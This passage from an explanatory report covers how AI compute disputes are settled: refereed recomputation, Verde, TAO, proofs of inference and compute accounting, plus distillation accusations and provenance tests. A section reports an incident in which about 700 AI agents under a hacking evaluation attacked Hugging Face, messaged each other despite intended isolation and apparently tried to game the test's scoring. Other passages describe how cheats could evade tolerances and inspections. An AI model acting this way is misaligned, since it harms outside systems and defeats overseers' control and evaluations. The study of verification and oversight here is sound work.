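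The experiment also assumed that both models were honestly looking for the right answer. The map-maker's own agent wouldn't be, because conceding would cost the map-maker money, so a joint search suits two neutral models that the parties hire together better. The experiment's questions all had a correct answer, unlike a dispute over who should bear a shortfall that the agreement never mentioned.

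Searching for the crux can be useful even if the models never agree. If the lab and a data seller disagree about the results of a long analysis, two neutral models might trace the difference to a single calculation. The parties could then have someone repeat that calculation instead of asking a jury to vote on the whole analysis.

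## Recomputing disputed work

When two parties disagree about a calculation, someone can repeat it. This is harder with AI because the calculations are very long, and two people who honestly run the same one may get slightly different results.

Suppose the biology lab pays a provider $2,000 to train an open model on the lab's data. The model has a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The order specifies the starting model, the data and their sequence, the source of any random numbers, and one million training steps. The finished model performs badly, and the lab suspects that the provider stopped early. The lab has no suitable hardware, so it pays a second company, the checker, to run the same job. The checker gets different parameters. Either company could be at fault, and repeating all million steps would cost a referee as much as the original job.

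### Narrowing the dispute to one step

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed how a referee with little computing power can find out who is right about a disputed computation. The procedure, refereed delegation, relies on the fact that if two computations start in the same state and end in different ones, they must first diverge at some step.

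The state of a training run is everything the next step needs, mainly the parameters and some running averages. Each company sends the referee a hash of its final state, so it can't change its result later. The referee then asks both for a hash of the state after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the companies diverged in the second half of the run, and otherwise in the first half. The referee asks about the midpoint of that half, and so on. If the provider stopped after step 700,000 and passed off that state as the final one, the search begins like this:

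| Round | Step checked | Hashes | Stretch still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | match | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | differ | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | match | 625,000 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | match | 687,500 to 750,000 |
| 5 | 718,750 | differ | 687,500 to 718,750 |

Twenty rounds are enough to narrow the dispute to a single step, because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. A run twice as long would need only one more round. The referee then obtains the state after step 700,000, checks that its hash matches the one both companies gave, runs step 700,001, and compares the result with their two answers.

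Lying about a midpoint can change which step the referee recomputes, but it won't help the provider beat an honest checker. After every round, the companies agree on the state at the start of the remaining stretch and disagree about the state at the end. An honest checker's hashes all come from the real computation, so its answer for the last remaining step will match the referee's.

This guarantee holds only if at least one of the two companies is honest. If both stopped at step 700,000, their hashes would match and the lab would never learn of the problem. If they cheated in different ways, the referee would catch one of them but might accept the other's wrong result. Teutsch and Reitwießner's *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), the design for TrueBit, rejects the assumption as too strong, because a network of purely self-interested parties may not include an honest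 one.

Canetti and colleagues tested a prototype for Windows programs on commercial cloud servers. Their journal article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also gives a method that needs only one round but works for a narrower class of computations. The halving procedure has since become the basis of several systems that process transactions for Ethereum, including Arbitrum and Optimism.

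### Why honest computers disagree

The halving procedure assumes that two honest companies will reach identical states, but with neural networks they often don't. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation. Even when the computer rounds every step correctly, the result can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because the computer rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101, because it rounds 100.8 up.

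A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, adds thousands of such terms in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip's design, memory and software. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *TAO* that even the same GPU can produce slightly different results in two runs. When they compared four types of GPU, the outputs of a typical operation differed by roughly 0.000001 to 0.00001.

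These differences rarely matter to a user, but any difference changes a hash completely. If the provider and the checker used different GPUs, their hashes would probably differ from the first step even if both did all the work. The referee would then reject whichever company had added the numbers in a different order from the referee's chip, and the referee's result might match neither company's. A tiny difference can also change which word the model picks in a written answer, and every later word depends on that choice.

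### Verde's fixed order

One solution is to make everyone add in the same order. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) built RepOps, a library of operations that does this, and describe it in *Verde*. Several of them work for Gensyn, a company developing a network for outsourced machine learning.

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each entry in the resulting matrix is a separate sum, so a GPU can compute many entries at once without changing the answer. RepOps allows this but adds the terms of each sum one at a time, in a fixed order.

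Verde also speeds up the search. Hashing the state of a billion-parameter model takes about 2.5 seconds, so hashing it after each of the million steps would take 29 days. Instead, each company saves the model's state at, say, 100 points during the run and sends all 100 hashes together. The referee finds the first mismatch, and both companies rerun that hundredth of the job, saving another 100 states. They do this once more to reach a single step. The search takes three rounds instead of 20, and each company reruns about 1% of the job. Saving 20 states at a time would need less storage, but each company would rerun about 5%.

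A single training step can still be too much work for the referee. Verde therefore divides the step into operators, such as one matrix multiplication, and each company lists them in an agreed sequence with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The referee looks at the first entry that differs. If the companies name different operators, the referee consults the lab's order. If they give different inputs, the referee traces the input back to an earlier result that both accepted. Someone has to recompute the operator only if the outputs alone differ, and doing so takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

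The fixed order slows the GPU because it can't split up each sum. Arun and colleagues measured the extra time compared with standard software:

| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion) | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion) | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
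| Llama (8 billion) | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (partial retraining only) |

If prices rise in proportion to time, the lab's $2,000 job would cost $3,340 on an A100. The lab would pay the extra $1,340 whether or not a dispute arose, because the checker can reproduce only runs that used the fixed order. A full check would cost another $3,340. Checking one job in ten at random would bring the average cost to $3,674 per job, or 1.8 times the original price. On the cheaper T4, a run and a full check would together take about 9.5 times as long as one ordinary run.

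These figures probably understate the slowdown for most providers. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers, and the figures compare it with standard software at the same precision. Many providers save time by using 16 bits or fewer, and they would lose that saving too. RepOps also guarantees identical results only for jobs on a single GPU, while developers train their largest models on thousands. A smart contract could in principle act as the referee, but Ethereum's programs have no built-in floating-point arithmetic, and Arun and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

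### TAO's tolerance

Yao and colleagues let each provider use its normal software, and they accept small differences in the results. Suppose the lab later pays the same provider for an answer from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and suspects that the provider used a smaller model to save money.

Before anyone uses the model, its owner publishes hashes of its parameters and structure, along with a tolerance for each operator. To set the tolerances, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) and compared the results between every pair of GPUs. For each operator, they recorded the whole distribution of differences, including the median and the most extreme 1%. They then tripled the largest figure for any pair and input as a safety margin.

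The provider sends its answer with a hash, and the answer becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set period. To challenge it, the lab or a company it hires must rerun the model and find a difference larger than the tolerance. The provider then divides the computation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output exceeds its tolerance. The two repeat this within that part until only one operator remains. Halving each time took 13 rounds for Qwen3-8B. For BERT-large, a smaller language model, dividing into 12 or more parts each time cut the search from about 11 rounds to about three.

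There are two ways to judge the last operator. The cheap one uses a mathematical limit on rounding error. If a computer adds n numbers one by one and each operation has a relative rounding error of at most u, the total error can't exceed

(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|x<sub>1</sub>| + |x<sub>2</sub>| + ... + |x<sub>n</sub>|).

For 32-bit numbers, u is 2<sup>−24</sup>, so with 4,096 terms the limit is about 0.00024 times the sum of their sizes. Rounding errors usually partly cancel. If they are independent and average zero, the error stays below roughly 4u√(n − 1) times that sum with at least 99.93% probability. With 4,096 terms, this limit is about 16 times smaller.

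Even the smaller limit is much larger than the differences that GPUs produce when providers run the model honestly. In the language models that Yao and colleagues tested, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. If the provider's result is within the theoretical limit but outside the measured tolerance, a small committee reruns the operator and votes on whether to accept it.

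The settings TAO needs slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. In a dispute, after the run that revealed the discrepancy, the challenger's search took up to as much computing as another full run. Recording a dispute on an Ethereum test network used about two million units of gas, which Ethereum uses to calculate fees. That is roughly the cost of a hundred simple transfers, so it would be hard to justify for a single cheap answer.

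None of the 1,000 honest runs led to a false accusation, which is encouraging but consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. A new chip or software update could raise the rate until someone recalibrates the tolerances.

### How much cheating fits inside the tolerance

Yao and colleagues also simulated a provider that knew every tolerance and altered the intermediate results as far as the tolerances allowed, aiming to make the model choose a particular wrong word or label. The attack never succeeded against the measured tolerances, even when they were three times as wide. It succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B against the smaller theoretical limit alone, and in up to 12.6% against the worst-case limit. TAO's protection against a skilled cheat therefore depends on most of the committee being honest.

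Despite the zero success rate, a cheat might still be able to change an answer when the two leading words are nearly tied. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the target words in this test were chosen at random from the whole range. They typically started about 18 to 26 points behind the leading word, and the attack closed the gap by only about 0.8 points. A similar attack might put the runner-up first if it started less than 0.8 points behind. A gap of 0.8 points means the leading word is only about 2.2 times as probable as the runner-up, which is common in ordinary text. Yao and colleagues suggest that the parties agree in advance on a rule for breaking near-ties, which would reduce the provider's freedom to choose.

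This loophole would not help a provider that only wants to save money, because the attack costs more than running the model honestly. It could help one that wants to steer an answer, for example towards a product. If the provider is instead using a smaller model, as the lab suspects, the differences should be far outside the limits.

TAO's experiments covered running models but not training them. For training, Yao and colleagues propose finding the disputed step first and then the disputed operator within it. But small differences in one step carry over to the next, so two honest runs might drift far apart over a million steps. A checker would probably have to restart from the provider's own saved states and compare short stretches of training.

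### Proofs that need no second run

Verde and TAO both require someone other than the provider to rerun the work, which is impossible if the provider will not let even a trusted checker see its model. A cryptographic proof lets the provider show that it ran an agreed computation without anyone rerunning it, and the proof does not depend on a second party being honest.

Checking a result can be easier than recomputing it. For example, to test whether matrix A times matrix B equals C, a checker picks a random column of numbers r, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares the final product with C times r. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, and a wrong C will almost never pass. Proof systems apply related random tests to an entire model. The provider must first commit to its intermediate results so that it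 can't adjust them to suit the test. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the model and those results from the checker.

Proofs used to require far too much computing for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a proof system that needed 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with seven billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a different system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a full inference by a model of that size. Arun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

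That estimate is out of date. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token exchange with Qwen2.5-32B, a model four times the size of Qwen3-8B, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof cost 6.4 cents at public prices, and someone could check it in 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. A 16,384-token exchange took 398 seconds and cost 28 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running Solberg's version of the model, or about 90 times as long as running a standard 8-bit version. Running an eight-billion-parameter model twice with Verde takes about four times as long as one ordinary run. Recomputation's advantage over proving has therefore shrunk from a factor of thousands to perhaps ten or twenty.

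Other systems remain much slower, partly because of the hardware. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, took 526 seconds for 16 tokens on an ordinary processor.

Sable avoids the floating-point problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which the provider has to serve to customers. This version chose the same next word as the original 86% of the time and was slightly worse at predicting text. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's parameters. Sable therefore suits open models, which a checker could rerun anyway. It still has an advantage, because the lab doesn't have to rely on an honest checker or committee and can prove its case to an arbitrator months later.

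Solberg describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system for checking a secret model's answers without revealing its parameters. It handled Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, at 111 tokens per second on one H100. But by default each proof checks only one token of the answer, and the system can't detect whether the provider cut the reply short. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove answers from models running on normal floating-point software, which would remove the need for a special version. Song is an independent researcher, and others still need to confirm the main result, a 450-second proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

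An alternative that takes less computation is to check a small random sample of the intermediate results. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that a provider can commit to all of them in 5.8 milliseconds and that checking a sample takes 12 milliseconds. The guarantee is weaker because it depends on a substitute model producing a noticeably different pattern of results.

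None of these systems would settle the dispute over the lab's million training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image classifier. At that rate, a million steps would take 28 years. The paper proposes proving the quality of the finished model instead. The provider commits to the parameters, the customer chooses test texts, and the provider proves how well the model performs on them without revealing the parameters. The proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though these times cover only the main operations.

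Such a proof can't show how long the provider trained the model, and a model whose training stopped at step 700,000 might still pass the test. If the provider has handed over the model, the lab can run the test itself and doesn't need the proof. The method would be more useful if the provider kept the model and sold access to it.

### Trusting the chip's maker

A provider can also run the job in a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The chip signs a record of the code it ran, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and the lab checks the signature. Nobody has to rerun the work, and the provider can use normal floating-point arithmetic and keep its model secret.

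In exchange, the lab has to trust the manufacturer's design and hope that nobody has extracted the key. The provider, which is the party accused of cheating, keeps the chip in its own building and can tamper with it for months. Yao and colleagues cite research in which attackers learned about the data inside a chip by measuring its power use. They also warn that secure hardware is slow, but their evidence dates from 2022, before GPUs with a built-in secure mode became widely available, so the slowdown may be much smaller now.

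Secure hardware has to be part of the original agreement, because a chip can't certify a job that it ran earlier in its normal mode. Verde and TAO also require planning, since the provider must use the fixed order or commit to its results before a dispute arises. If the provider saved nothing during an ordinary training run and the lab becomes suspicious only afterward, the lab can test the finished model but probably can't prove how many steps the provider ran.

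### Correct work that the customer did not want

Suppose the referee finds that the provider completed all million steps exactly as ordered and that the checker made the mistake. The lab still has a bad model, perhaps because its order set the size of each adjustment ten times too high, so training never settled down. Recomputation would reproduce the bad model perfectly, but it can't determine whether a competent provider should have noticed the problem and warned the lab. An arbitrator would have to decide that, because it depends on what the agreement required.

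Likewise, a proof that Qwen3-8B wrote a reply doesn't show that the reply is true or useful. If the lab had ordered "a model that classifies our images well", there would be no agreed computation to repeat.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the idea of two competing parties to judging how good a model is. Two powerful rivals, at least one of them honest, help a weaker party assess the model more accurately and with less work than it could alone. The lab could use such a method to find out whether the provider's model or the checker's classifies its images better. But the lab and the provider would first have to agree on what "better" means, and if the original order didn't define it, each will now prefer the definition that favours its own side.

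## Establishing the facts between rival developers

Recomputation works when a customer ordered a definite job and the provider kept its records, but disputes between rival developers usually meet neither condition. Larkfield may suspect that Osmund broke a pledge to limit its training, copied Larkfield's model or let its agents attack Larkfield's servers. In each case, much of the evidence is on Osmund's machines, and Osmund does not want a competitor to inspect them. A third party has to do it, and both companies need a reason to believe its findings.

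### Accounting for every chip

Suppose the two companies agree that neither will use more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model until outside experts have tested its previous one. Osmund can easily show Larkfield the training runs that complied, but showing that it had no other runs is much harder.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes compute accounting, in which inspectors match all large-scale use of AI chips to declared, permitted work. If declared work kept the chips busy the whole time, they had no time for a forbidden run. The proposal is mainly for agreements between states, but the inspected party can also be a company. Baker and colleagues count chips because AI chips have few other uses, unlike electricity, and take up a lot of space, unlike an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick.

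Suppose Osmund has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Over 90 days they provide 21.6 million chip-hours, and Osmund's declared jobs account for 95% of them. An H100 typically performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour in training, so the missing 1.08 million chip-hours could hide a run of about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is well below the agreed limit, so Osmund is cleared. If the limit were 10<sup>24</sup>, the same accounts couldn't show whether Osmund had exceeded it. Seven data centres with gaps this size could together hide a run above the agreed limit.

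The declarations themselves may be false, so inspectors can pick random segments of a declared run and repeat them. If Osmund had made up 5% of the segments, repeating 60 would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. Osmund might still be able to fabricate records that pass, and Baker and colleagues list better tests as an open problem. Power meters offer a separate check, because a secret job would make the declared jobs look unusually slow or make the chips draw more power than those jobs need.

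Inspectors also have to rule out data centres that Osmund never declared. Osmund only has to get past one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, secret work in a known data centre 90% of the time and a secret data centre 30% of the time, their chance of catching Osmund is about 30%.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that the vast majority of verification methods need years of research before they can be used, but that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

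| Method | Ready? | What it would miss | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Yes | What the chips are computing | The size and layout of the site |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Mostly | A small, loyal team | Whatever employees know |
| Satellite images | Yes | Small or disguised sites | The outside of the building |
| Power meters and similar sensors | No | Secret jobs within the margin of error | The rough pattern of activity |
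| Devices that record traffic between chips | No | Encrypted traffic, unless the owner shares the key | Data from the jobs |
| Repeating declared jobs on trusted chips | No | Undeclared jobs and skilful fabrications | The model, code and training data |
| Security features inside the chips | Partly | Anything on a chip whose security somebody has broken | Little, if the features work |

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a forbidden training run when more people know about it. If 50 employees know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, inspectors have a 64% chance of hearing from at least one. With five employees, the chance is 10%.

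Security features inside chips could eventually give the most precise answers, but their record is poor. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in this type of technology from Intel and AMD, according to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues. Owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Looking for a data centre that nobody declared

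Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors can no longer find a data centre if it has fewer than about 10,000 H100s. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plants that stand out in satellite images. A program for spotting data centres in such images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

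The estimate comes from a single study and assumes the owner is not hiding the site. If owners do hide sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret ones with as many as 100,000 chips. Sales records narrow the range a little. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving around a million untraced.

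How much this matters depends on the limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips would reach 10<sup>24</sup> in about a month, and a satellite would probably miss them. Reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take 100,000 chips about ten months, and a site of that size would be difficult to hide for so long. The strictest limits are therefore the hardest to police. The problem also grows with time, because better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations, so the limit has to fall.

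An owner can also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with about 5,000 chips each could train one model together, so they would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings. Tracking chips is feasible for now because one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes nearly all the chips.

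If two companies, Osmund and Larkfield, had a private pact, secretly rented chips would be a greater concern than secretly built data centers. Osmund could rent chips from a cloud provider through a firm Larkfield has never heard of, so checking compliance would also require the cloud providers' records.

### What an inspection gives away

A full declaration would contain Osmund's models, training data and code, which would be valuable to a rival. The instruments could also be used for spying, since a device that records traffic between chips is similar to one a thief would install.

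Baker and colleagues suggest a trusted cluster, a small data centre with divided control. The inspectors supply and operate the computers, while the developer guards the building and controls everything that leaves it. Osmund's files go in, the tests run, and only a short result comes out, such as whether Osmund complied. This arrangement is more balanced than the one in the JAMS rules, where the accused company sets up the secure environment by itself. However, Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and want work on it to begin early.

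A short result is little help when the evidence is ambiguous, as when an employee has only a vague suspicion or an odd power reading may have an innocent cause. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly drastic responses for such cases. The inspectors can ask for an explanation, then examine the suspicious site more closely, then ask for permission to read the code. In an emergency, they can demand that the developer switch off its chips while they investigate.

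Each step reveals more of Osmund's business or costs it more money, so Larkfield could harm Osmund just by continuing to raise doubts. The pact should therefore let the inspectors decide when to go further. It should also set the limit carefully, because confirming that Osmund stayed below 10<sup>25</sup> operations does not show that its model is safe.

### The accusations against three Chinese companies

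A developer that suspects a rival of distilling its model starts with better evidence, because the rival had to send requests to the developer's own servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

| Accused company | Exchanges | How Anthropic connected the accounts to the company |
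|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and data attached to requests that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Data attached to requests that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Similar data, and timing that matched the company's published product plans |

Anthropic also reports that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

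Evidence like this could persuade a neutral examiner, but Anthropic only described it in its post. The post contains no logs or account records, and its one sample prompt is an approximation. Anthropic probably had good reasons to withhold the rest, since the logs might contain other customers' data and reveal its detection methods. It did share technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and authorities. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same activity on their own platforms, but Anthropic does not name them, and any that compete with the accused companies would not be neutral.

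The traffic also doesn't show which of the 13 million exchanges MiniMax used. Only the company's training records could show that.

The accused companies said little at first. CNN asked all three for comment, but its article, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026), contains no reply. DeepSeek had also not publicly answered a similar accusation that OpenAI sent to a US congressional committee earlier that month.

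The dispute resumed in July 2026, after Moonshot released a powerful model called Kimi K3. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). These dates count against the idea that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable's outputs, but a developer can run a final round of training on another model's answers within days. The dates also have no bearing on Anthropic's February accusation, which involved older versions of Claude.

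Shen also quotes researchers who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and complained that the officials had not justified them. Some pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. This objection is legal rather than factual, since Moonshot could have distilled Claude without infringing any copyright.

China's commerce ministry responded to a joint warning from several US agencies on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures. Three weeks later OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation as well, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

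No neutral body appears to have examined the American companies' logs or the Chinese companies' training records. For that to happen, the accusers would have to trust the examiner with their detection methods, and the accused would have to voluntarily let an outsider search their data.

In a dispute between two American companies, Elon Musk acknowledged under oath that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its model Grok, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, has no private means of making Moonshot's managers testify.

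### Testing whether one model learned from another

An accuser can also examine the suspect model. Soon after K3's release, people shared a screenshot in which it called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's Russian news report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This is suspicious, but K3 might have learned to do this from Claude conversations posted online.

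A test of provenance must estimate how similar two models would be if neither had learned from the other. Suppose Larkfield finds 100 multiple-choice questions that both its model and Osmund's get wrong. Each question has three wrong answers, and the models choose the same one 66 times. If they picked among the wrong answers at random, 66 or more matches would occur less than once in a billion tests. But if the baseline is the 60% agreement that Kim, Garg and colleagues measured, that many would occur about 13% of the time, so Larkfield has almost no evidence that one model learned from the other.

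Larkfield can get a better baseline by testing other models it knows are innocent. Suppose it tests 19 of them and Osmund's model resembles Larkfield's more than any of the 19 do. If Osmund's model were innocent and otherwise comparable, it would be equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The chance of accusing an innocent model, called the false-positive rate, is therefore 1 in 20. A rate of 1% would require 99 innocent models of a similar age and size. There may not be that many, partly because so much of the web is now text that other models wrote.

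Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) used this kind of comparison on more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. Their test identified 80% to 90% of the models derived from a suspected source, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were correctly identified. But the test looks for models made by adapting an existing one. A model trained from scratch, partly on the answers of a rival's model, may resemble that model much less.

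Even a test with a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations when most of the models tested are not copies. Suppose Larkfield tests 50 rival models, five of which are copies of its own, and the test detects 80% of copies. With a false-positive rate of 5%, Larkfield would on average accuse four guilty developers and 2.25 innocent ones, so more than a third of its accusations would be false. With a rate of 1%, about a tenth would be false.

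Larkfield could do much better by preparing evidence in advance. It might invent 20 obscure questions, secretly draw one of ten equally plausible answers to each, and train its model to give those answers. It would deposit a hash of the list with a third party so it couldn't change the list later. A model with no connection to Larkfield's would match about two of the 20 answers, and eight or more only about once in 2,400 tests. Larkfield can calculate this rate because it drew the answers itself. The method works only if Osmund happens to collect those answers, and Osmund could remove them if it learned about them.

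Even a perfect test would prove only that Larkfield's outputs had influenced Osmund's model. Osmund might have copied them from public websites, or trained on outputs from a third company's model that had learned from Larkfield's. A negative result wouldn't clear Osmund either, because it could have rewritten the answers before using them. The most convincing evidence would be a match between answers that Larkfield sent to suspicious accounts and text in Osmund's training data. To find a match, an examiner needs Larkfield's logs and Osmund's data in the same place, such as a trusted cluster.

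### The attack on Hugging Face

The victim of an attack by AI agents may not know whom to accuse. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that somebody had attacked its systems a few days earlier. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage.

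OpenAI published the report on 26 August, the same day Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published theirs. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR as an independent organisation brought in to examine the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

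The investigators must have relied heavily on OpenAI's records for findings like these. Hugging Face could check what had reached its own servers, but not what the agents had sent to each other, so METR's account is only as complete as the material OpenAI provided.

Fortune gives the same figure of about 700 agents for the three reports. The agents' aim is harder to establish than their number. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Tom's Guide describes them as trying to cheat. The difference matters more to OpenAI's engineers, who have to prevent another intrusion, than it would to a claim for damages by Hugging Face, because the agents entered its systems without permission either way.

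Neither METR nor Redwood could order a remedy. OpenAI decided for itself to pause some of its training for two weeks and rewrite its safety rules, as Axios reported on 18 August. A US senator later opened an inquiry. Private fact-finding was possible because OpenAI had accepted that its agents were probably responsible. If it had denied this, Hugging Face would have needed a court to obtain the records.

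### Evaluators inside the companies

METR is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got into outside organisations' systems, so it is the closest thing the industry has to a standing investigator. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with about the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six technology companies then signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

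Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, was awkward because the two companies already ran a joint business group and Anthropic agreed to pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, gives the evaluators more independence. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic's hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to publicly without revealing what they cover. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators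 published, so the terms apparently improved during negotiations. Other evaluators have less independence, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

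Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). One wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, some employees may now decide that talking is too risky.

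These arrangements are for assessing risks to the public and would be of limited use to a rival with a complaint. METR may not see customer data at Anthropic, which presumably includes most of the traffic behind the distillation accusations. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. That separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means METR can't simply compare what its people learn at Anthropic with what they learn at OpenAI.

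Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state and the bank can't replace them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A rival might not trust an evaluator chosen by the accused company, and a Chinese developer would be unlikely to regard an American organisation as neutral.

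A standing investigator would need consent from both companies before any dispute arose, a right to see both sides' records, and money that neither controlled. Developers could all pay a fixed levy, for example, and an appointing body could choose investigators from several countries for each case. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a useful model for the investigator's role. It investigates air crashes and publishes the probable cause, but it can't fine an airline, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

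### Why inspectors do not punish

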